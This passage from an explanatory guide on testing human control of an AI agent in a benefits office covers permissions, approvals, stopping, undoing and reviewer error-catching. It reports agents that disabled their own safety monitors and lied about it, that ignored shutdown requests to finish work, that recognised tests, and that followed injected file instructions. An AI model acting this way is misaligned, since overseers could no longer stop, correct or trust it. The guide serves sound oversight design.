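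One of his metrics shows why the critics worry. His autonomy score is one minus the share of decisions that a system makes without meaningful human review, a chance to override or a way to contest the result. His sample scorecard requires at least 0.80. Suppose the benefits office handles 1,000 decisions a week. Caseworkers sign 900, and the agent makes the other 100, all suspensions, on its own. If the office counts every signature as meaningful review and no suspension as reviewed or contestable, it scores 0.90 and passes. Yet no one has checked the suspensions, and caseworkers may have signed the other 900 decisions without reading them.

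*EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating the ethics of AI agents, responds to the complaint that ethics is too subjective to measure by treating reliability as a property of a well-specified scoring guide, whatever concept is being scored. This addresses the worry that two assessors would give different scores, but two assessors could agree perfectly on the 0.90 without that figure being justified.

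Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that social scientists have measured contested concepts such as democracy for over fifty years. They debate whether a definition reflects what people care about separately from whether a particular test measures what the definition describes. Applicants and caseworkers can join the debate about the definition without knowing any statistics, but AI developers often skip it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which more than half of the AI benchmarks used contested definitions or had none.

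The benefits office could define review like this: "The caseworker has opened the documents behind the refusal and had the time and authority to change it." An applicant may object that opening a payslip isn't the same as reading it, and the office can then improve the definition before anyone discusses log files. It can also pair conflicting measures, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recommends as a protection against Goodhart's law. A caseworker who rejects every draft catches all the wrong ones, so the office should also count how many correct drafts she rejects.

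The office does better to keep the threshold and print the definition of the value above it, so that people can dispute either. Without thresholds, the head of benefits has no agreed ground for holding back an agent that the vendor calls ready. The definition is needed because, as critics rightly say, a threshold alone proves little about a contested value.

### Items that should remain questions

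Some matters should have no pass mark, either because people still disagree about what failure would look like or because the answer is a choice and no test could settle it. The benefits office keeps these as questions for discussion:

- Should an AI agent have the power to suspend payments at all?
- Which applicants would find it hardest to complain, and has anyone asked them?
- How much longer may people wait for a decision in exchange for fewer wrong ones?
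- Are caseworkers losing the ability to decide a case without the agent?

Each question still needs an owner, a date and a written answer with reasons. A mixed team is useful. In Prégent and Grinbaum's sessions, lawyers turned quickly to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness. Some groups never reached agreement, and the trainers advise letting such disagreements stand instead of forcing a consensus.

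If a caseworker mentions during a discussion that applicants without a phone learn of a suspension only when their landlord complains, the office knows whom it needs to protect and from what, and it can start again at step one.

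## Designing and testing human control: permissions, overriding, stopping and undoing

The EU AI Act deals with human control of high-risk systems in a single article, which puts the main duty on the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, the provider must deliver the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
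- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows that it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

Understanding, awareness and interpretation depend largely on training, explanations and how attentively people review. Overriding, reversing and stopping depend mostly on engineering, and a team can test much of it before any caseworker uses the system.

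The article sets no time limits or pass marks and requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". It lets the provider either build a safeguard into the system or describe one for the deployer to set up. The vendor could therefore deliver an agent with a stop function and leave the benefits office to decide who may use it and when. Before signing, the office can ask the vendor which safeguards it will have to set up itself.

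### Four properties of meaningful human control

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) at Delft University of Technology proposed a fuller account of what such control requires. They took up an idea from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine could kill someone without anybody being responsible. An earlier theory required the system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons, and at least one person involved to understand both the technology and its moral effects. Engineers can't build much from those conditions, so the team derived four properties that are more practical.

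**An explicit domain.** Makers of automated cars specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones, since a hammer can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. The benefits agent can probably read a doctor's letter and estimate how far someone can walk, but the director has ruled that it will never handle disability claims, so they are outside its domain.

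A user's understanding of who is doing what should match how the system operates. Otherwise, a driver and an automated car may each act as though the other has control. In the benefits office, a caseworker might see "scheduled" beside a suspension and assume that it is waiting for her to check it, when the software will carry it out at midnight whether or not she does.

**Matching responsibility to authority and ability.** People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A caseworker who is held responsible for a refusal therefore needs real power and enough time to change it, as Crick also argued, and the skill to see when it needs changing. The Delft team gives the example of a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs the system's recommendations.

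**Links between the system's actions and people's decisions.** When the director lets the agent suspend payments, she should know that she is answerable for the resulting suspensions. Records should be good enough for anyone looking into a suspension to trace it back to her decision.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed these properties through discussion across disciplines and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-scored job interviews, but did not test them in a trial. They also warn that a yes-or-no check cannot settle whether a system stays within its moral boundaries. The properties are most useful as a source of checklist items. "The agent stays within its moral domain" is too broad to test, so a checklist would need a more specific item, such as "no disability claim receives a draft decision."

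### Why an instruction to the model is not enough

The easiest way to control the agent would be to write the rules into its instructions: leave disability claims alone, ask before suspending a payment, and stop when a supervisor says so. AI models usually follow such rules, but not always. One of the 35 IBM developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) said that an agent can break its rules, which makes them "not really constraints".

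OpenAI reported two cases from its own coding work in October 2026 in which AI agents disabled safety monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reported that both agents were working on assigned tasks. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

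The benefits office doesn't need to settle that question. Suppose a supervisor tells the office's agent to stop bothering caseworkers with duplicate notices. However the agent interprets this, it should not have permission to turn off the alert for an unusual number of suspensions.

Models can also forget instructions or receive conflicting ones. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long tasks. It trained a model to do better, but also added a separate monitor that can pause the work and alert the user. In another OpenAI case, quoted on the blog thezvi, a model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the project's files contained instructions to publish them on GitHub. The model followed the files, and got around a restriction on outside access to do it. The benefits agent reads documents from thousands of strangers, and some of those documents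 may contain text that looks like an instruction.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured how often models stop when told to. They inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and gave seven models a way to check that a request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. One model failed 11.7% of the time on one set, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and still didn't stop, explaining that they had work to finish. In most failures on two of the three sets, the model kept working without saying that it was refusing, so a log of explicit refusals would have missed them.

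These rates come from programming tasks, so they can't be used to predict what a benefits agent would do. But at ten stops a year, a 3.6% failure rate would mean about a 31% chance of at least one failure that year.

A model trained to obey every stop message will also obey false ones. In a smaller experiment, Biyani and colleagues planted false stop requests in the files the models were reading and gave the models no way to check them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen 3.8 27B, which had most often ignored genuine requests, never stopped. An applicant could therefore halt a very obedient benefits agent by adding a line of text to an uploaded payslip. If the stop is a switch in ordinary software that only authorised staff can operate, the model doesn't have to judge whether a message is genuine.

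### When a model can recognise the test

A behavioural test is good evidence of how a model will act in a benefits office only if the model would behave the same way there as in the test. A model that can recognise a test might behave differently during it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the tendencies that have become a major challenge for safety testing in practice.

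Suppose a model complies in all 300 stop tests but recognises 80% of them as tests. In the worst case, the recognised tests provide no evidence about real use, and only the other 60 count. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 1% to just under 5%. If the model recognises all 300, the office has learned only that the model can comply.

Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge how likely each of their transcripts was to come from a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tasks from two standard benchmarks averaged over 0.9 even before the stop request appeared. Recordings of real developers' conversations averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with it. The same judges gave transcripts of genuine use an average of 0.81, so the 0.79 is weaker evidence that the tests looked artificial than it appears. The scores are also the judges' estimates, which may differ from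 what the tested models detected.

The benefits office can make its behavioural tests harder to recognise by building them from its own past cases, with the names changed, and by sending the stop request late in the work. In the recorded conversations, late requests looked less like tests than early ones. A better precaution is to choose controls that can be tested without the model's cooperation. For example, a mail system that blocks letters after a stop does so whether or not the model suspects a test.

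### Decisions the agent never makes

The benefits office begins its control items with the decisions it will not delegate: disability claims, accusations of fraud and permanently ending someone's support. All of these require judgement about a person's circumstances, and a mistake could affect that person for years.

To test the item, someone submits forty cases from the forbidden categories. In some, the forbidden question is easy to miss, as when a rent application mentions a disability on its fourth page. Every case must reach a caseworker without a draft, a score or a suggested outcome.

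False passes typically involve an agent that influences a decision without making it. If an agent sorts disability claims into "likely" and "unlikely", and busy staff rarely get to the "unlikely" ones, the agent has in effect refused those claims. A policy document that lists the forbidden decisions is not evidence of a pass or a fail.

### The narrowest permissions that suffice

Security engineers use "least privilege" to mean giving a program only the access it needs. For AI agents, Casper and colleagues recommend adjusting permissions to fit the current task. While the benefits agent reads an application, it can open that applicant's file and nothing else. It has access to the mail system only while sending a letter. It never has access to bank details, its own permissions or the software that monitors it.

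A recital to the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself".

To test an agent's permissions, the tester should bypass the model and use the agent's login credentials to try everything the agent shouldn't be able to do, such as opening a stranger's file or changing an account number. The receiving system has to reject every attempt. If she instead asks the agent to open the file and it declines, she has tested only the model's behavior, and the credentials might still give access to the whole archive. Credentials often allow too much when an agent runs under an employee's account and inherits all of that person's access.

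### Actions that wait for approval

Nobody can approve every step of an agent that takes hundreds of steps a day. Singapore's guidance on AI agents, which Casper and colleagues summarise, suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user has marked as off limits. The office sorts its agent's actions by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily staff could reverse it.

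| Action | Can staff reverse it? | Harm if it is wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a missing payslip | Yes, with a second letter | Small | The agent acts alone, and staff check a sample |
| Drafting a refusal | Yes, until someone signs it | None before signing | A caseworker signs or rewrites it |
| Sending a refusal | Only by sending a correction | Distress, or an applicant who gives up | The agent sends only the signed text |
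| Suspending a payment | Yes, if the money arrives before the rent is due | Debt or eviction | Two people approve it separately |

The law doesn't require the second approval for suspensions. Article 14 requires two people only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. The stricter recommendation comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* suggests that more than one person independently review high-impact decisions, such as withdrawing funds.

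As delivered, the office's agent fails this item because it suspends payments without anyone's approval. It would also fall short of the advice in a non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025). One of the guide's two examples is a system that proposes financial aid for families. The agency recommends that an official validate each proposal, and advises against relying on later corrections when the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. The office therefore withholds permission to suspend payments until the vendor has built an approval step.

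That step needs two tests. In the first, the caseworkers approve a suspension, and the tester then changes the amount or date before it takes effect. The payment system must reject the altered version. In the second, nobody responds to the approval request, and the payment must continue. Approval steps often seem to work when they don't, for example because a request counts as approved when it times out, or because a single "yes" to a general plan lets the agent carry out ten separate actions. Neither test shows whether the caseworkers would notice a mistake, so that needs a separate test.

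Casper and colleagues propose relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable for payslip requests, where the office will soon have thousands of results. But a good record with payslips is little evidence of how the agent will handle suspensions, so the office has to check the agent's record on each type of action before relaxing approval for it.

### An override that takes effect

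When a caseworker changes a refusal to an award, the applicant should receive the money. To test this, a tester overrides a set of dummy decisions, follows each one through to the payment system and the outgoing mail, and looks again a week later. The system passes this check if every payment and letter still matches the override.

The delay matters because when a test wrongly passes, the override has usually worked only temporarily. The screen may correctly show "approved" that afternoon, but then the agent processes the file again overnight, finds the same payslip and restores the refusal. A test that only checks the screen that afternoon would miss the reversal.

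An override can also work and still go unused. If accepting a draft takes one click and changing it takes a page of justification, caseworkers in a hurry will accept it. The EDPS asks whether override controls are easy to reach and whether the organisation measures how quickly staff react. The office could time how long it takes to accept a draft and to change one, and should remove any step required only for overrides unless it needs the information for its records.

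Frequent overrides are a warning sign. The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient and the organisation should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks. For example, if caseworkers rewrite every third draft, the office should send the agent back to the vendor.

### A stop that leaves cases in a safe state

The office's stop item already sets the number of trials and how quickly letters and suspensions must cease, but designers still have to decide where to put the switch. Casper and colleagues recommend giving the surrounding system the privilege to stop the agent, through mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning. In the benefits office, the stop cancels the agent's credentials and freezes the mail and payment queues, so the agent may go on composing letters but can no longer send them.

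To test whether the stop works without the model's cooperation, the office replaces the model with a simple script that ignores the stop and keeps requesting actions. The stop passes only if the surrounding systems reject every request.

The office's first drill, in which queued letters still went out, revealed one false pass. Another occurs when an agent replies "I have stopped" while a scheduled job it created earlier keeps running. Biyani and colleagues counted such a reply as compliance in their study, but they note that it doesn't show that the process has ended for good.

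Article 14's "safe state" requires some thought about what the agent was doing. AESIA's other example is an insulin pump, where simply cutting off the supply could endanger the patient. The benefits office has a similar problem. If a stop froze all payments, it would prevent wrongful suspensions by leaving every tenant without money. The office defines its safe state like this:

- existing payments continue at their last approved amount
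- pending suspensions lapse, and unsent letters wait for a person
- each unfinished case goes to a named caseworker, with its next deadline

After each drill, the tester picks twenty cases that were in progress and checks them against the list.

A supervisor may hesitate to stop everything over one odd letter, so Casper and colleagues also describe smaller steps, such as slowing the agent, pausing it or cutting it off from one sensitive system. The office adds a switch for each type of letter. It also follows the EDPS's suggestion to give staff formal authority to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal, because a caseworker who expects trouble for a false alarm will probably wait until she is certain.

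### Undoing, within a time limit

Stopping the agent doesn't restore the payments it has already suspended. Casper and colleagues cite a proposal from Google Cloud to bundle an agent's actions so that staff can reverse each bundle as a unit. One suspension might change the payment record, send a letter to the tenant and notify the landlord. Undoing it should correct all three, because restoring the payment does little for the tenant if the landlord still thinks the rent has stopped.

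The time limit for undoing a decision should depend on how soon the decision would cause harm. The office requires the money to reach the tenant before her rent is due, and in any case within one working day. A tester suspends dummy payments, reverses the suspensions and checks the result in the payment system.

Testing one reversal at a time can easily produce a false pass. If restoring a payment by hand takes fifteen minutes and a faulty rule suspends 200 payments on the same evening, restoring them all takes fifty hours of work, or most of two days for four caseworkers. The office therefore tests 200 reversals at once and fails the item if any tenant has to wait longer than the limit.

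Some actions cannot be undone. A tenant who has read a refusal may already have borrowed money or decided not to appeal. Developers in the study by Lee and colleagues also reported that some of their agents' actions were irreversible. When the office finds such an action, it moves it to the approval item, because the harm can only be prevented before the action is taken.

### A fallback that staff can still run

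People will hesitate to press stop if they don't know what happens next. AESIA pairs its requirement for immediate deactivation with a continuity plan that allows the process to recover. The plan has to match the staff's current skills. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that people who rarely take part in a task may lose the ability to do it, and the EDPS suggests periodically testing how operators decide without the system.

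Four times a year, the benefits office switches the agent off for a day without warning the caseworkers. They decide real cases from the documents, and a colleague checks a sample of the results. If 200 cases arrive on a normal day and ten caseworkers can each decide eight by hand, they finish 80 and the other 120 join the queue. Three days without the agent would leave 360 people waiting. The drill shows that the office needs a rule for whose case comes first, which might start with tenants whose rent is due that week.

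This item passes if, without the agent, a normal shift can decide all the urgent cases on the day they arrive. The most common mistake is to accept a written manual as a pass. It is also a mistake to pass a drill in which only the two longest-serving caseworkers take part, or one that reveals that the scanned documents open only through the agent's own screen.

### How developers rank and handle these risks

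A vendor's developers may prioritize these controls differently from the benefits office. Lee and colleagues asked 35 developers from different product teams to rank five risks that applied to their own agents and explain the order. The developers mostly judged a risk by its effect on the product. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, thirteen whether people would adopt it, and eleven the consequences of breaking regulations. Wider harms, such as lost jobs and lost privacy, ranked lower. Developers also gave less priority to risks that seemed easy to fix, so they might neglect simple engineering tasks such as narrowing an agent's permissions.

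Many of the controls the developers used are on the office's list. Seven developers had people confirm or revise the agent's actions, eight limited its tools or surroundings, and nine controlled which data and tools it could reach. Some designed actions so that users could undo them. But each restriction also made the agent less valuable to buyers. One developer said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work the controls required, and fifteen said they had limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their job.

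Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on AI models. A second model that checks the first can be useful, but it can fail in the same way. The benefits office can avoid this problem by using ordinary software for permissions, stopping and undoing.

All the participants worked at one company and already had experience with such risks, so developers elsewhere may give the risks less attention. The ranking is still a useful warning for a buyer. A tenant whose payment the agent suspends is not the vendor's customer or a user of its product, and her missed rent won't appear in its adoption figures. The office can give the vendor a commercial reason to care about her by writing the control items into the contract and withholding the final payment until the agent passes them.

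## Testing whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

The override test confirms that a caseworker's correction reaches the payment system, but not that she will notice when a draft needs correcting. Suppose the agent drafts 400 decisions a day in a busy season and gets 5%, or 20, of them wrong. If the caseworkers catch 80% of these, they correct 16 and sign the other 4, so the office sends out about 80 wrong decisions a month.

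Caseworkers will also sometimes "correct" a draft that was right. With N drafts, an agent error rate of e, a catch rate of c, and a share f of correct drafts that caseworkers wrongly change, the total is:

wrong decisions = N × e × (1 − c) + N × (1 − e) × f

If caseworkers wrongly change just 1% of the 380 correct drafts, they add nearly 4 wrong decisions, which almost doubles the total. At 4.2% they add 16, as many as they catch, so review no longer reduces the number of wrong decisions.

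### Why a person in the loop may control nothing

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The clearest measurement of it in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. A real product would probably be wrong less often, so these figures can't predict what happens in a clinic, but they are a reason not to assume that experience protects the office's longest-serving caseworkers from automation bias.

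Lack of time makes this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving.

A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system. If the caseworker sees only the agent's summary of an applicant's income, she can't tell that the agent counted the March payslip twice. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did, so the caseworker needs the payslips themselves.

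Even a caseworker who finds the mistake may lack the authority to correct it, or may expect trouble for slowing the queue. Crick cites Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that such policies often rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and so may give false reassurance about a flawed system.

Finally, reviewers lose skills they no longer use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets in handling its failures. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them makes people worse at overseeing them.

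### Physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial of what reviewers do when a system they have reason to trust gets worse. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI system offering its own answer for each. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in four blocks of ten recordings.

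| Block | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians without it |
| 3 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians without it |
| 4 | 0% | 58% |

In the first block, the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. Later they rejected many of its mistakes, but they still did worse than physicians who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's answer.

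Few of the 48 participants realised that the AI was failing. Afterwards, only 6 mentioned a decline, and when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed one. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) similarly concluded in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Half of the physicians had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Schlicker and colleagues expected this technique, called cognitive forcing, to help. It made no difference overall, and in the last block the physicians who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for the others. Their initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so some of them must have replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one. Their confidence in their own judgement had fallen sooner than their trust in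 the AI. The researchers suggest that the 96% figure may have led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

The results for the last block are harder to interpret because the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. The physicians had no patient to examine and very little other information. A caseworker with the applicant's documents has more information, though she may also have a longer queue.

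Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. People and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The benefits office can test both, because it already switches the agent off for a day four times a year and checks a sample of the decisions caseworkers make by hand. Suppose caseworkers get 97% of decisions right on those days. If an update then lowers the agent's accuracy to 85% and caseworkers catch half of its errors, 92.5% of decisions will be right. That meets the first standard but not the second, so applicants would be better off if the office switched the agent off.

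### Design changes that helped, and one in dispute

The evidence on having reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the AI's suggestion is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view became more likely to defer to it. Judging first also leaves a record for auditors and could help preserve skills. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends the practice and uses the share of decisions with such a record as an indicator of good review. But every physician who judged first in the heart-sound trial left such a record, so the office shouldn't accept these records as evidence that caseworkers catch errors.

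A change to the screen did help in a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged across three different AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

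The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. A traffic light could direct a busy caseworker to the drafts that most need her time. It could also mislead her, because several models may make the same mistake and put a green light beside a wrong refusal. Before adopting a traffic light, the office should measure how many errors caseworkers catch in drafts marked green.

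Feedback may help too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a flaw that the automatic checks didn't reveal. One program, for example, left out refunds when it added up a customer's charges. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of hidden flaws they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

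Overall, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden flaws. In 65 cases they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many participants just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. To expose the refund error, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. Similarly, a caseworker who adds up the agent's income figures again will get the same total, but comparing the dates on the payslips will reveal the duplicate.

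Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a flaw, so caseworkers' confidence would be a poor guide to whether they had caught the system's errors. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks they failed and 10.8 minutes on those where they succeeded, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the flaws and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that the office should choose reviewers who know the benefit rules well, even if they are new to the software.

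Vigilance may also fade quickly. When a hidden flaw came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 flaws. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same weakness across research on human oversight. The benefits office therefore has to test whether its own caseworkers catch the system's errors in its own cases.

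### What a low override rate can mean

The easiest figure for the office to collect is the override rate, the share of drafts that caseworkers change. Suppose they change 4 of the day's 400 drafts. The override rate is 1% whether the agent made only four mistakes and the caseworkers found them all, or it made 20 and they signed 16 wrong decisions.

The office knows how many errors it seeded, so it can use them to tell a good agent from inattentive reviewers. If caseworkers catch 90% of the seeded errors, the office can estimate from their four corrections that the agent made about 4 ÷ 0.9, or between four and five, real mistakes. If they catch only 20%, the estimate rises to 4 ÷ 0.2, or 20. Both estimates assume that the four corrections were right, which a colleague has to check, and that the seeded errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

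That second assumption is the difficult one. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who fixed a hidden flaw ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the flaw. An office that seeds only obvious errors could report an excellent catch rate while its caseworkers miss most real mistakes. The benefits office runs its test like this:

1. A tester collects real mistakes from appeals and audits, including awards that should have been refusals.
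2. She rebuilds each one in an invented applicant's file, with the documents that a caseworker would need to find it.
3. The software adds about five a day to the ordinary queue at random times, which makes 300 in three months.
4. The mail and payment systems block these cases, so that a missed error can't affect a real person.
5. The tester counts an error as caught only if the caseworker reaches the right decision. Marking the draft as "odd" and signing it anyway is a miss.
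6. At the end of each month, caseworkers see which kinds of error they missed.

The office delays feedback to caseworkers because immediate feedback might make them unusually alert for the next few drafts and raise the measured catch rate. It applies its pass mark to the lower end of the confidence interval. It also reports the catch rate for each type of error separately, because the average could be 80% even if nobody catches one type.

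Caseworkers should know that the office seeds some drafts with errors, but not which ones. Mitchell and colleagues support the method but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and managers could reuse the data to judge staff. A caseworker who fears for her job may hunt for the seeded errors instead of reviewing the cases. The office reports individual results under code numbers and responds to a bad month with breaks, different duties or training, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

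### How many minutes a case needs

Once the office can measure the catch rate, it can vary how long caseworkers have for each draft. The catch rates below are invented, but the office could measure its own by trying each time limit for a few weeks.

| Minutes per draft | Catch rate | Review hours for 400 drafts | Wrong decisions sent each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 60% | 33 | 8 |
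| 10 | 80% | 67 | 4 |
| 20 | 90% | 133 | 2 |

Increasing review time from two minutes to five per case takes 20 more hours of work a day and stops six more wrong decisions, at a little over three hours each. Increasing it from ten minutes to twenty takes 67 more hours a day and stops only two more. The office would get the same benefit if the vendor halved the agent's error rate and caseworkers kept to ten minutes.

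There is some evidence for diminishing returns of this kind, although the reviewer was an AI model. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked company accounts containing planted errors. It caught about a third of the errors when it looked up one line and all of them when it looked up nine. The model's instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Nine lookups came to 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the accounts were wrong.

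The benefits office can do a similar calculation. At ten minutes per draft, caseworkers spend 67 hours to catch 16 errors, or just over four hours per error. An appeal against a wrong refusal could easily take that much staff time, and the applicant could also miss her rent.

The office also needs enough reviewer time. If ten caseworkers can each spend six hours a day on review, together they can spend ten minutes on each of 360 drafts, which leaves 40 unreviewed each day. If the office insists on clearing the queue, reviews will be quicker, and it won't have measured what share of errors reviewers catch at that speed. If it keeps to ten minutes per draft, 200 applicants will be waiting by the end of the week unless it finds two more caseworkers.

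### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

The EDPS published its checklist on human intervention in May 2026 for EU institutions, as an aid to reflection and not a formal compliance test. An earlier briefing (EDPS, 2025) defined effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Many boxes on the checklist, though, cover only whether an arrangement exists, so an organisation that measures its error detection rate at 20% can still tick the box for measuring it. The benefits office therefore adds its own requirements.

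| EDPS suggestion | How a tick can mislead | What the benefits office requires |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum workload per shift | The maximum is far too high | No more than 36 drafts per caseworker, at ten minutes each |
| Authority to halt the system without reprisal | Nobody has dared to use it | Every caseworker practises a halt, and the office records what followed each real one |
| Regular simulated anomalies | Staff recognise them | 300 seeded errors based on real mistakes |
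| Measured detection and override rates | Managers see only the override rate | The head of benefits gets both each month |
| More than one reviewer for grave decisions | The second reviewer sees the first one's answer | Two caseworkers decide separately, and the office records disagreements |
| Audits of a sample of logs | The sample contains only refusals | A random 10% of all decisions, including awards |
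| Tests of staff without the system | Only the best staff take part | Everyone on shift decides cases by hand |

The EDPS also suggests that reviewers do no other tasks during oversight work, and that they get "cool-down" periods if their decisions are grave or distressing. When the system changes, the organisation should reconsider its oversight arrangements, because earlier training may no longer apply. The benefits office should therefore test its reviewers with a new round of seeded errors after each change of model.

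How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. If two caseworkers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%, and the 20 wrong drafts would lead to fewer than one wrong decision a day. But if the errors in 16 of those drafts are easy to spot and the errors in the other 4 don't show on the caseworkers' screen, each caseworker still catches 80%, but both miss the same four and the second review adds nothing. The office can find out which case is closer to its own by giving two caseworkers the same seeded errors and comparing which ones they miss.

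The log sample can reveal kinds of mistake that the office doesn't already know about and so couldn't include among the seeded errors. A ten per cent sample of the 400 daily decisions gives the auditor 40 to check each day. If 4 of the 400 are wrong, she should find about two a week, provided she works from the original documents and has time to read them. She also checks the agent's draft in each sampled case, so the office can estimate the agent's error rate before review.

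The EDPS warns against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention, but doesn't define "frequent", so the office has to choose a limit. It uses the audited error rate of the unreviewed drafts, and returns the agent to the vendor if the rate stays above 5% for a month. The override rate would be a poor basis for the limit, because if the head of benefits had to withdraw the agent once caseworkers changed 5% of drafts, she would have a reason to discourage them from changing any.

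### The dispute over the value of human review

Mitchell and colleagues think human review can work, but not with agents as developers currently build them. They want developers to take reviewers' needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities. For example, an agent might group related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together, or ask her before a high-stakes approval what evidence would change her mind. They also want employers to schedule breaks for reviewers and not let people review work they would benefit from approving.

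They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent's user is asked to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also admit that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Their paper is a position paper, and it leaves most of their proposals for others to test on agents.

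They also warn that if the vendor trains its model on caseworkers' approvals, hurried approvals of bad drafts will train the model to treat those drafts as good. Over time, the agent might learn to write drafts that are easy to approve. The office could reduce this risk through a contract that lets the vendor train only on decisions an auditor has checked.

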